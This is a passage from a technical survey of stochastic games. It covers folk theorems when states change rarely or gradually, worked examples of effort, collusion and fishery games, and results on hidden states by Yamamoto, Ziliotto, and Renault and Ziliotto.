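A payoff is in the lower bound, V₊(s), if it belongs to a collection that meets both conditions with a margin ε > 0. Every payoff within ε of the collection must be feasible in the above sense, and every payoff in the collection must exceed the floor by at least ε. If the signals in each state satisfy the rank conditions of Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, the players can reach all the payoffs with a given margin once the periods are short enough. The players provide incentives as in a repeated game, by adjusting continuation payoffs after each signal while the state lasts. When the state changes, the continuation payoff does not depend on the latest signal.

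If there are finitely many states and each V(s) has a nonempty interior, the two bounds agree in almost all games, meaning that V(s) is the closure of V₊(s) for every s. The exceptions have zero volume in the space of payoffs and transition rates. When the bounds agree and the rank conditions hold, V(s) is the limit of E_δ(s).

The proof stretches a game by choosing a point inside each V(s) and changing the payoffs and rates so that every ψ moves away from this point by a factor η slightly above 1. All the payoffs in the original V then have slack in the stretched game. As η rises, the total volume of the sets rises, and it jumps wherever V is larger than V₊. The volume is bounded, so there can be only countably many jumps, and almost every η avoids them.

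The theorem doesn't require irreducibility. There can be several absorbing states, as when the first firm to make a breakthrough captures the market for good. Each starting state then has its own limit set.

### When effort only breaks even

In one of Pęski and Wiseman's exceptions to the theorem, player 1 can make an effort in state 1 and player 2 can make one in state 2. Making an effort lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. The state changes at rate 1 whatever the players do, and each player can guarantee a payoff of at least 0 by never making an effort.

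If both always make the effort, the player whose state comes first pays before receiving anything. From state 1, player 1's payoff is

−(1 + δ)/(1 + 2δ) + 2δ/(1 + 2δ) = −(1 − δ)/(1 + 2δ),

which is −0.036 at δ = 0.9 and −0.003 at δ = 0.99. In the limit it is exactly 0, while player 2 gets 1. V(1) is therefore a full triangle, with corners (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1/2, 0). Yet for every δ below 1 the only equilibrium payoff is (0, 0), however well the players can monitor each other.

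To prove this, let ℓ be the highest value of 2v₁ + v₂ that any equilibrium gives in state 1. By symmetry, ℓ is also the highest value of v₁ + 2v₂ in state 2. Player 1's effort doesn't change the weighted sum in state 1, because 2 × (−1) + 2 = 0. So ℓ can come only from continuation payoffs in state 2, which have weight δ/(1 + δ). In state 2, v₁ + 2v₂ ≤ ℓ and neither payoff is negative, so 2v₁ + v₂ is at most 2ℓ. This gives ℓ ≤ 2δℓ/(1 + δ), so ℓ = 0 because δ < 1.

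A small change in the payoffs removes the problem. If effort gives the other player b instead of 2, and the players see each other's actions, both can exert effort in equilibrium when δ ≥ 1/(b − 1), which is about 0.91 for b = 2.1. If b is below 2, the limit set shrinks to (0, 0). Pęski and Wiseman prove in general that when each V(s) has an interior, every payoff in V is an equilibrium payoff of some game with almost the same payoffs and rates. A modeller who isn't certain of the exact numbers therefore has no reason to exclude any payoff in V.

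When b = 3 in the same game, restricting the players to Markov strategies limits what player 1 can get. Under Markov strategies, player 2 is willing to make the effort every time in state 2 only if player 1 makes it with probability at least 2/3 on every visit to state 1, including the first. In the limit, no Markov profile that meets the floors in both states gives player 1 more than 5/9 from state 1. But if player 1 rests until the first change of state and both players always make the effort after that, player 1 gets 5/6 and player 2 gets 1/6, and neither ever expects less than 0.

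### Threats that must survive a change of state

As in Sorin's game, a payoff can exceed the ordinary minmax payoff after every history and still be unattainable. Pęski and Wiseman find a different cause in a game whose second state is absorbing. Player 1 chooses the row.

| State 1 | A₂ | B₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **A₁** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **B₁** | 0, 1 | 2, 2 |

| State 2 | C₂ | D₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **C₁** | 4, 0 | −1, −2 |
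| **D₁** | 9, 2 | 0, −2 |

The rate of leaving state 1 is 1/δ whatever the players do, so ψ is exactly the average of the payoff in state 1 and the continuation payoff in state 2.

In state 2 each player can hold the other to 0. In state 1 the ordinary minmax payoff is therefore 1/2 for each, the average of 1 now and 0 later. Suppose the players choose B₁ and A₂ in state 1. In state 2, player 2 chooses C₂ and player 1 chooses D₁ with probability 1/10 and C₁ otherwise, which gives (9/2, 1/5). From state 1 the payoffs are

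1/2 × (0, 1) + 1/2 × (9/2, 1/5) = (9/4, 3/5).

Both players always expect more than their minmax payoffs.

But player 1 gets at least 5/2 in every PPE. In state 2, player 2 can secure 0, and player 1 gets at least 4 in every feasible payoff that gives player 2 at least 0. Player 1 can choose A₁ until the state changes and expect at least 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 4 = 5/2. Holding player 1 to 0 in state 2 would require player 2 to lose 2 per period forever, and no equilibrium in state 2 can make up for that loss. The floor e₁ reflects this because its continuation payoffs come from V, where player 1's lowest payoff in state 2 is 4.

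If the players see all actions, (9/4, 3/5) is a Nash equilibrium payoff when periods are short. Nash equilibrium doesn't require threats to be credible, and here the threat is never carried out. In a repeated game that satisfies the conditions of the folk theorem, dropping the credibility requirement adds almost no equilibrium payoffs when players are patient.

Private strategies can also add more here than in a repeated game. Suppose two lovers and a chaperone each choose B or C. The lovers get 1 if they match and the chaperone chooses differently, and 0 otherwise. The chaperone gets the negative of their payoff. Everyone sees the chaperone's choice, but the lovers' choices become public only with probability 0.2. The best PPE gives the lovers 1/4, with each player choosing B or C with equal probability.

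The lovers can do better if each uses private knowledge of their own previous choice. After a period in which they earned 0 and nobody saw their choices, they are twice as likely to have chosen differently as alike. If one of them now repeats the previous choice and the other switches, they match with probability 2/3. Very patient lovers who do this every second period average 0.275.

Suppose this game is played in an absorbing state, and in the first state the lovers get 0.26 and the chaperone gets −1. Play moves to the absorbing state only if all three agree. In every PPE the lovers refuse, because they would get at most 0.25 there. With private strategies all three prefer to move there, since the lovers get 0.275 and the chaperone gets −0.275. In a repeated game where the folk theorem holds for PPE, private strategies can add only payoffs that put some player below their ordinary minmax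 payoff.

### Why rare changes are poor signals

When the chance of a change per period is fixed, patient players can use the next state as evidence of what the others did, as in the L/R game. This may fail when periods are short. In another of Pęski and Wiseman's examples, two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 + G and the other player gets −L, where L > G > 0. The players get no signals besides the state, which changes at rate γ. Each new state reveals the actions played in the period in which the change occurred, and the state has no other effect.

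A player who defects for one period gains (1 − δ)G. The others find out only if the state changes in that period, which has probability (1 − δ)γ, and the worst punishment lowers the continuation payoff from 1 to 0. Always cooperating is therefore an equilibrium only if

(1 − δ)G ≤ δ(1 − δ)γ, or G ≤ δγ.

If G exceeds γ, shortening the periods does not deter defection. With G = 2 and γ = 1, defecting at δ = 0.99 gains 0.02, and the expected punishment is about 0.01. At δ = 0.999, both are a tenth as large. If the chance of a change were instead fixed at 0.1 per period, the expected punishment at δ = 0.99 would be 0.099, which is more than enough to deter defection.

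Partial cooperation also fails when G > γ. Suppose the players cooperate today with probabilities c₁ and c₂, and let T be the highest total payoff in any equilibrium. A player who cooperates must expect at least G/(δγ) after a revealing change, so (c₁ + c₂)G/(δγ) ≤ T. Since L > G, today's total payoff is at most c₁ + c₂, and so T is also at most c₁ + c₂. These two bounds give T ≤ δγT/G, so T = 0 when G > γ.

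This game meets conditions F1 and F2 of Hörner and colleagues, under which the next state counts as evidence of players' actions. But when periods are short, a punishment that depends on a change of state in a given period has about the same weight as a single period's payoff, like a one-period punishment in a repeated game. Pęski and Wiseman therefore require the rank conditions to hold for the signals alone.

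A change of state can still deter a deviation if the change itself lowers the deviator's payoff enough. A fleet that overfishes gains 1 per unit of time and raises the rate of depletion by 8. Depletion lowers its payoff by 5/7 − 4/7 = 1/7, so the expected loss is 8/7 per unit of time, slightly more than the gain. If overfishing raised the rate by only 6, the expected loss would be 6/7, and the threat of depletion alone would not deter overfishing, however short the periods.

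Pęski and Wiseman's positive result depends on each signal staying equally informative as the periods shrink, so that the number of signals players see before the state changes grows without limit. In many markets, information arrives at a roughly constant speed, so a day's sales reveal less about a rival than a month's. Abreu and colleagues show that less accurate signals over shorter periods can undo the benefits of quick reactions. Pęski and Wiseman leave open how this would affect their theorem.

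### Collusion when demand lasts

The limit sets are easy to compute for one class of oligopoly games. Pęski and Wiseman let the state describe general market conditions, which change on their own, and each firm's technology or costs, which depend on that firm's actions. Any firm can be inactive, which gives it 0 and never hurts the others. A firm whose rivals are all inactive can always earn a positive payoff. Each firm's floor is then 0 in every state, and a firm that stays inactive gets only this floor while doing what is best for the others. Threats are therefore no harder to carry out in one state than in another.

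For each direction λ, the highest weighted sum of payoffs from state s solves

c(s) = max over a of [λ · r(s, a) + Σₜ γ(t | s, a) c(t)] / [1 + γ(s, a)].

This is a planner's problem with a unique solution. If the signals meet the rank conditions, the set of equilibrium payoffs from s converges to the set of nonnegative vectors v that satisfy λ · v ≤ c(s) for every λ.

Suppose two firms can earn 3 together in a boom and 1 in a slump, and booms and slumps each end at rate 1. Their total payoffs satisfy c(boom) = (3 + c(slump))/2 and c(slump) = (1 + c(boom))/2. The firms can divide, in any proportions, up to 7/3 if they start in a boom and up to 5/3 if they start in a slump. Full collusion is possible even in booms, when Rotemberg and Saloner's firms may have to lower their prices. With frequent price changes, a firm that undercuts has the market to itself only briefly, and most of the boom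 is still to come.

### States that drift

Some states change all the time, but only a little. Each fishing trip slightly reduces the stock of fish, for example, and advertising slowly raises brand awareness. *Equilibrium Payoffs in Stochastic Games with Gradual State Changes*, a 2014 draft by Pęski and Wiseman, models such cases with a continuous range of states. The probability of a step in each direction is fixed, and the step's size is proportional to the length of the period. The pseudo-instantaneous payoff becomes today's payoff plus the expected rate at which the continuation payoff changes as the state moves.

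Here the state can again serve as a signal, because it may change in every period. The rank conditions apply to signals and steps jointly, as in F1 and F2.

One of the draft's examples is a game of favours in which the state runs from 0 to 1. At 0, player 1 can give player 2 a benefit of 7 at a cost of 1, and at 1 player 2 can do the same for player 1. Payoffs in between are weighted averages of those at the two ends. The state moves up with probability 1/3 and down with probability 1/3, except that it cannot move past either end. The draft sets δ = 1/2 to keep the arithmetic short, so each step has size 1/2 and play visits only 0, 1/2 and 1. If both players always do favours, their payoffs are (0, 6) starting from state 0, (3, 3) starting from the middle and (6, 0) starting from state 1.

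Neither player can get less than 0 in equilibrium. From state 0, the equilibrium payoffs must lie in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (6/7, 0) and (0, 6). The highest equal payoff in this triangle is 0.75 each, compared with 3 each when starting from the middle. Player 1 has to give favours before receiving any, and at this discount factor the later favours barely make up for what player 1 gives up.

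The draft again has an upper and a lower bound, but they don't quite match. The lower bound requires three kinds of slack: payoffs must be feasible and above the floor with a margin, the signals must be sufficiently informative, and continuation payoffs must not vary too steeply with the state. For a fixed period length, the lower bound approaches the upper one in almost all games as the slack goes to 0. But less slack may require shorter periods, and shorter periods change which states are reachable. It is an open question which restrictions on the game would close the gap.

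### Choosing a limit

The ratio γ is a rough guide to which limit suits a situation. Suppose firms discount at 5% a year. If demand shifts once every two years on average, γ is 10 and only 9% of a firm's discounted payoff comes before the first shift, so the limit for very patient players is a good approximation. In the fishery, multiplying all the rates by 10 moves the payoffs from 5/7 and 4/7 (about 0.71 and 0.57) to 0.67 and 0.66. If the state is a technology that changes once every 20 years on average, γ is 1 and half of the payoff comes before the first change, so an analysis that ignores the starting state would be badly wrong.

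Which model fits also depends on how often players act relative to changes in the state. The model with fixed transition probabilities per period fits two fleets that choose a catch once a season and see the stock change between seasons. The model with rare changes fits firms that set prices daily between breakthroughs, or businesses that deal with each other every week under a policy that changes only with the government. The gradual model fits boats that decide every morning whether to go out, because the stock they share is always changing.

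## What if the state itself is hidden?

Firms often set prices without knowing how strong demand is, and fishing crews don't know how many fish there are. Yamamoto (2019), in *Stochastic games with hidden states*, studies games in which players see each other's actions and a noisy public signal, but never the state. The signal may depend on both the current state and the next one. Players would eventually learn a fixed state from the signals, but they can remain uncertain forever if the state keeps changing.

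### The shared belief as the state

Players who start with the same belief and see the same actions and signals always hold the same belief. This is true even after a deviation, because everyone sees it. If the belief μ gives probability μ(s) to state s, the players choose a and the signal is y, Bayes' rule gives the next state t the probability

μ′(t) = Σₛ μ(s) p(t, y | s, a) / Σₛ μ(s) p(y | s, a).

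Suppose demand is in a boom or a slump and stays the same from one period to the next with probability 0.9. Sales are good with probability 0.8 in a boom and 0.3 in a slump. Two firms initially think a boom and a slump are equally likely, and then they see good sales. The probability that this period was a boom is now 0.4/0.55, or 0.73. Demand may change before the next period, so the firms expect a boom then with probability 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.68. After bad sales, they would expect one with probability 0.28. A second period of good sales would raise the probability from 0.68 to 0.78.

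The belief now serves as the state. Everyone knows it, and together with the players' actions it determines their expected payoffs today and the probabilities of tomorrow's belief. The firms may also choose an action because it will give them information about the hidden state. If they charge so much that sales are equally bad in booms and slumps, they learn nothing, and a belief of 0.68 just moves to 0.65.

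However, there are now infinitely many states, because each new string of signals can lead to a new belief. The theorems for finitely many states therefore don't apply. One of their main conditions, that players can reach any state from any other, can't hold either. From any belief, players can reach only finitely many others in a given number of periods, so almost all beliefs are out of reach.

### When the starting belief stops mattering

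Yamamoto's folk theorem replaces Dutta's conditions on starting states with the same conditions on starting beliefs. As δ approaches 1,

- the set of feasible payoffs must converge to the same set V from every initial belief, and
- each player's minmax payoff must converge to the same number from every initial belief.

Let V* be the set of payoffs in V that give each player at least this limiting minmax payoff. If V* has full dimension and the players have a public coin, then every payoff in the interior of V* has a threshold below 1 such that, for every δ between the threshold and 1 and every initial belief, some equilibrium gives exactly that payoff.

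A game with one player can violate the first condition. The state alternates between A and B, and each period the player guesses which it is, earning 1 for a right guess and −1 for a wrong one. The player gets no signals and sees no payoffs until the game ends. A player who knows the initial state guesses right every time and earns 1 on average. A player who thinks A and B are equally likely at the start never learns which it was and earns 0 on average, however patient they are.

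If the state instead fails to switch one time in ten, the advantage of knowing the first state is multiplied by 0.8 each period, so the payoff is (1 − δ)/(1 − 0.8δ). The payoff is 0.21 at δ = 0.95 and 0.05 at δ = 0.99, and it goes to 0 as δ approaches 1.

The second version and the example with booms and slumps satisfy Yamamoto's full support assumption, which requires p(t, y | s, a) > 0 for every current state s, next state t, signal y and action profile a. Under this assumption, both conditions on beliefs hold.

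To see why this holds for feasible payoffs, let M be the highest value of some weighted sum of payoffs from any initial belief. If play starts from a belief that attains M, at least one of the possible beliefs after one period must have a value close to M, because a single period has a weight of only 1 − δ. Under full support, this new belief gives every state at least some fixed probability, say 0.1. The payoff of the best plan for this belief is an average of the plan's payoffs from the separate states, weighted by the belief, and none of these exceeds M. If the average is within 0.01 of M, each of them must be within 0.1 of M. The same plan is therefore nearly as good from every state, and so from every belief, and the gap vanishes as δ approaches 1.

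This part was known from the theory of a single decision-maker who can't see the state. The minmax payoff is harder to analyse, because one player maximises it while the others minimise it. Yamamoto compares it with what a player could get if the others used the punishment designed for the wrong belief. A similar averaging argument shows that a patient player gains almost nothing from this, even when the wrong belief is the one that helps that player most.

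### Punishments of random length

Dutta's punishments last a fixed number of periods T. This works because play with finitely many states settles into a long-run pattern. Beliefs about a hidden state may never settle like this, so for any fixed T, the deviator's average payoff over those periods could stay well above the minmax payoff.

Yamamoto ends each block of periods at random, using a public draw that continues the block with probability q after each period. A player's expected payoff from the block is then the same as from an infinite game with discount factor qδ, so the punishers can use the strategy that minimises the culprit's payoff in that game. If q and δ are both close to 1, the culprit gets little more than the minimax payoff.

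The order of the limits matters. With q = 0.99, a block lasts 100 periods on average. At δ = 0.9999, the current block has only about 1% of the total weight, so a small reward after the punishment is enough to make the punishers carry it out.

The culprit's opponents punish the culprit for K blocks. Suppose single-period payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and the culprit gets at most 0.1 on average during the punishment and 0.5 in the reward phase. With q = 0.99, Yamamoto's condition on K holds for K ≥ 4, so four blocks deter a very patient culprit from deviating again in the reward phase.

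The players also use blocks on the equilibrium path. If no single plan gives exactly the target payoff in a block, they use a public coin to choose among several plans that give it on average. The continuation payoff stays close to the target whichever plan they follow, because one block has so little weight.

### A fish stock that nobody can count

Full support is easy to check, but it excludes many natural cases, including every game with an observed state. Yamamoto's weaker condition concerns the support of the belief, the set of states with positive probability. There are only finitely many supports, even though there are infinitely many beliefs.

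- A set of states is globally accessible if there is some fixed π > 0 such that, from any initial belief, the players have a sequence of actions that brings the support inside the set with probability at least π.
- A set is uniformly transient if it is not globally accessible but, whatever the players do, a belief with this support leads with positive probability to one whose support is globally accessible.

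The game is uniformly connected if every set containing a single state is globally accessible or uniformly transient. The long-run feasible payoffs then don't depend on the initial belief. Under a second condition, robust connectedness, the floors don't depend on it either. Robust connectedness requires that, for each player i and each support, either the other players can bring about that support whatever player i does, or player i can escape from it. Beliefs from different starting points must also be able to reach the same support.

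The game of guessing A or B without signals isn't uniformly connected, because a player who knows the state will always know it and a player who is unsure will never find out.

One of Yamamoto's examples meets both conditions without full support. Two crews fish in a gulf that holds at most four units of fish. Each period, each crew decides whether to go out and catches zero, one or two units. The remaining stock then rises by one unit, falls by one or stays the same at random. Full support fails because the stock can't be 4 right after the crews have taken two units. But whatever the crews do, they may catch nothing for four periods in a row, and after that every stock from 0 to 4 is possible, so even crews that know the stock today will lose track of it.

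The folk theorem still holds if an empty gulf recovers only when both crews stay at home. Crews that know the gulf is empty and keep fishing will then always know it is empty, so the state 0 is not transient. But it is globally accessible, because if the crews wait for four periods and then catch one unit each in three consecutive periods, the highest possible stock falls from 4 to 3, then to 2, and then to 0. The floor is 0 from every belief, because a crew can always stay at home and a rival that always fishes eventually empties the gulf.

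Even weak signals can help. If the player who guesses between A and B gets a signal that is right 60% of the time, a simple count identifies the pattern with probability 0.97 after 100 periods, so a patient player earns nearly 1 from any initial belief. Yamamoto finds that if players can move between all the states and there are at least as many signals as states, the long-run feasible set is independent of the initial belief for almost all signal probabilities. The floors need a separate condition.

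### When actions are hidden too

If the players can't see each other's actions either, they may no longer share a belief about the state. Suppose the two firms choose quantities and see only the market price. When both hold back, the price is high with probability 0.8 in a boom and 0.3 in a slump. If one firm secretly overproduces, these probabilities fall to 0.5 and 0.1. Both firms start by putting the probability of a boom at 1/2, and the price turns out low. A firm that believes both held back now expects a boom next period with probability 0.28. The firm that overproduced knows that its own output may have caused the low price, and puts the probability at 0.39. Neither firm can base its cooperation or its threats on the other's belief, because it doesn't know that belief.

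Yamamoto (2017), in *We Can Cooperate Even When the Monitoring Structure Will Never Be Known*, first solves this problem for such a repeated Cournot game, in which firms choose quantities, and then solves it in general. The firms agree on a fictitious belief, say 1/2, and follow the plan that would be best if that belief were correct. As the averaging argument suggests, this plan gives nearly the same payoffs over a long block whatever the firms privately believe. Yamamoto calls such strategies pseudo-ergodic. The same approach works for punishments.

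The incentives must also work for every belief, so continuation payoffs must deter each deviation in every hidden state. This requires the signals to distinguish the current state as well as the players' actions, which is a stronger version of the full-rank conditions for repeated games. Under this condition, patient players can use public strategies to come as close as they like to any feasible payoff above the floor.

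Transfers between players are no longer enough. Even when the target is player 2's highest payoff, player 2 could gain a little by departing from the agreed plan to act on a private belief, so player 2's own continuation payoff must vary as well. Yamamoto shows that it can vary while staying within the set of equilibrium payoffs.

### A value that never settles

When two players with opposed interests see the state, the value of their game converges as δ approaches 1. Jean-François Mertens conjectured that it also converges when they have only partial information about the state. Ziliotto (2013), in *Zero-sum repeated games*, disproved this with a seven-state game in which the players see every action and payoff and only one player at a time has a real choice.

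The game has two sides, and player 1 gets 1 per period on one and 0 on the other. Player 2 wants player 1 to get as little as possible. Player 1 controls the exit from the 0 side, and player 2 controls the exit from the 1 side. The hidden part of the state is whether the exit is safe. If a player takes an unsafe exit, play stays on the same side forever. After a safe exit, play moves to the other side, where the exit is unsafe at first.

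A player who waits is equally likely to see good news or a signal that the exit is unsafe again. For player 1, each consecutive piece of good news halves the risk, so the possible risks are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. For player 2, the risk falls only after every second piece of good news, to 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on.

Waiting until the risk is as low as r takes about 2/r periods on average. A patient player who does this loses approximately

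r + 2(1 − δ)/r

per visit, counting both the chance of getting stuck and the time spent waiting. The best risk is r* = √(2(1 − δ)), with a loss of 2r*. At half or twice this risk, the loss is 2.5r*.

If r* is 1/16, both players can choose it. If it is 1/32, player 1 can choose it, but player 2's closest options are 1/16 and 1/64. Play moves between the two sides many times, and player 1's overall payoff approaches player 2's loss per visit divided by the sum of both players' losses per visit. This ratio is 2/4 = 1/2 in the first case and 2.5/4.5 = 5/9 in the second. The following values come from Ziliotto's exact formula, with play starting on the side where the payoff is 1.

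| 1 − δ | Best risk r* | Player 1's value |
|---|---|---|
| 1/512 | 1/16 | 0.531 |
| 1/2,048 | 1/32 | 0.568 |
| 1/8,192 | 1/64 | 0.508 |
| 1/32,768 | 1/128 | 0.559 |

As players become more patient, both losses shrink, but their ratio keeps changing, so the value has no limit. The proof that a limit exists when states are observed relies on a finite system of equations. It doesn't extend to hidden states because there are infinitely many possible beliefs about the state.

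The example doesn't contradict Yamamoto's theorem, because it violates both parts of the theorem's assumption. Its feasible payoffs depend on the initial belief, and its floors don't converge. The game has two absorbing states, so it also isn't uniformly connected.

### Equilibrium sets that jump

When players observe the state, one can always choose an equilibrium payoff for each δ so that the chosen payoffs converge as δ approaches 1. Renault and Ziliotto give a 13-state game with hidden states in which no such choice is possible.

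| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.3, 0.3 forever | 1 − v, v |
| **B** | v, 1 − v | 0.7, 0.7 forever |

If only one player chooses B, the two play a game like Ziliotto's, with value v to the player who chose B. If v is below 0.3, A is better whatever the other player does, since it gives 0.3 instead of v when the other chooses A, and 1 − v instead of 0.7 when the other chooses B. Both players then choose A and get 0.3 each. If v is above 0.3, B is always better, and they get 0.7 each.

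Renault and Ziliotto need v to vary by more than the gap between 1/2 and 5/9, so they make good news rarer but more valuable. Suppose that for player 1 it comes with probability 1/100 and divides the risk by 100, while for player 2 it comes with probability 1/1,000 and divides the risk by 1,000. If the best risk is 1/10,000, player 1 can choose it, but player 2's nearest option is 1/1,000. Player 2's loss is 10.1 times the best risk instead of 2 times, and v is about 10.1/12.1 = 0.83. If the best risk is 1/1,000, the players' positions are reversed and v is about 0.17. Both cases keep recurring as the discount factor approaches 1.

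The players also have a side game in which each decides every period whether the other gains or loses 0.02. The choice doesn't affect the chooser's own payoff, so every choice is consistent with equilibrium. The set of equilibrium payoffs is therefore a full square, with each player getting between 0.28 and 0.32 at some discount factors and between 0.68 and 0.72 at others. These squares don't overlap, so no selection of equilibrium payoffs converges, and the game has no uniform equilibrium payoff. Small changes in the payoffs don't remove the jumps between the squares, and neither does a mediator who talks to the players during the game.

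### How quickly beliefs forget

*Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition* (Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition that rules out such behaviour when two players have opposed interests. For every ε > 0, there must be a number of periods m and a probability q > 0 that work for every pair of strategies. Each pair must have a belief b such that, whatever the initial belief, the players' belief after m periods is within ε of b with probability at least q.

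In the example with booms and slumps, after seven periods of good sales, firms that were initially certain of a slump assign probability 0.84 to a boom, and firms that were initially certain of a boom assign it 0.85. From any starting point, seven good periods in a row occur with probability at least 0.3⁷, or about 0.0002. Yamamoto notes that the standard Doeblin condition fails for beliefs. The new condition requires only that beliefs with different starting points come close to each other, rather than coincide.

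Under this condition, each player has strategies that guarantee nearly the same value in all sufficiently long games, and the value doesn't depend on the initial belief. If m and q are known for each ε, an algorithm can approximate the value by replacing the beliefs with a finite grid. No algorithm can compute it exactly for all such games. Without the condition, no algorithm can approximate the value in general, even when there is only one player, who gets no signals. Chatterjee and colleagues also show that a weaker condition doesn't guarantee that a value exists. That condition is a natural extension to informative signals of one that does guarantee a value when players get no signals.

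### When players know different things about the state

In many markets, each player knows part of the state, such as a firm's own costs, and the others don't. Escobar and Toikka (2013) study games in which this private information changes over time and players can talk before they act. They show that patient players can come close to efficient payoffs if each player's information changes independently of the others' and can eventually move from any value to any other. Hörner, Takahashi and Vieille (2015) study similar games. As Yamamoto describes them, both papers look mainly at equilibria in which players report their information truthfully, so everyone knows the state before choosing an action. Truth-telling is hard to make worthwhile because a false report can affect a player's payoffs until the influence of today's state has worn off. Hörner, Takahashi and Vieille measure this effect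 with blocks of random length that grow as players become more patient, whereas Yamamoto fixes the average length first. Hörner, Takahashi and Vieille also study equilibria in which some players keep their information to themselves and the public belief serves as the state, but only when players' information is independent and doesn't affect one another's payoffs.
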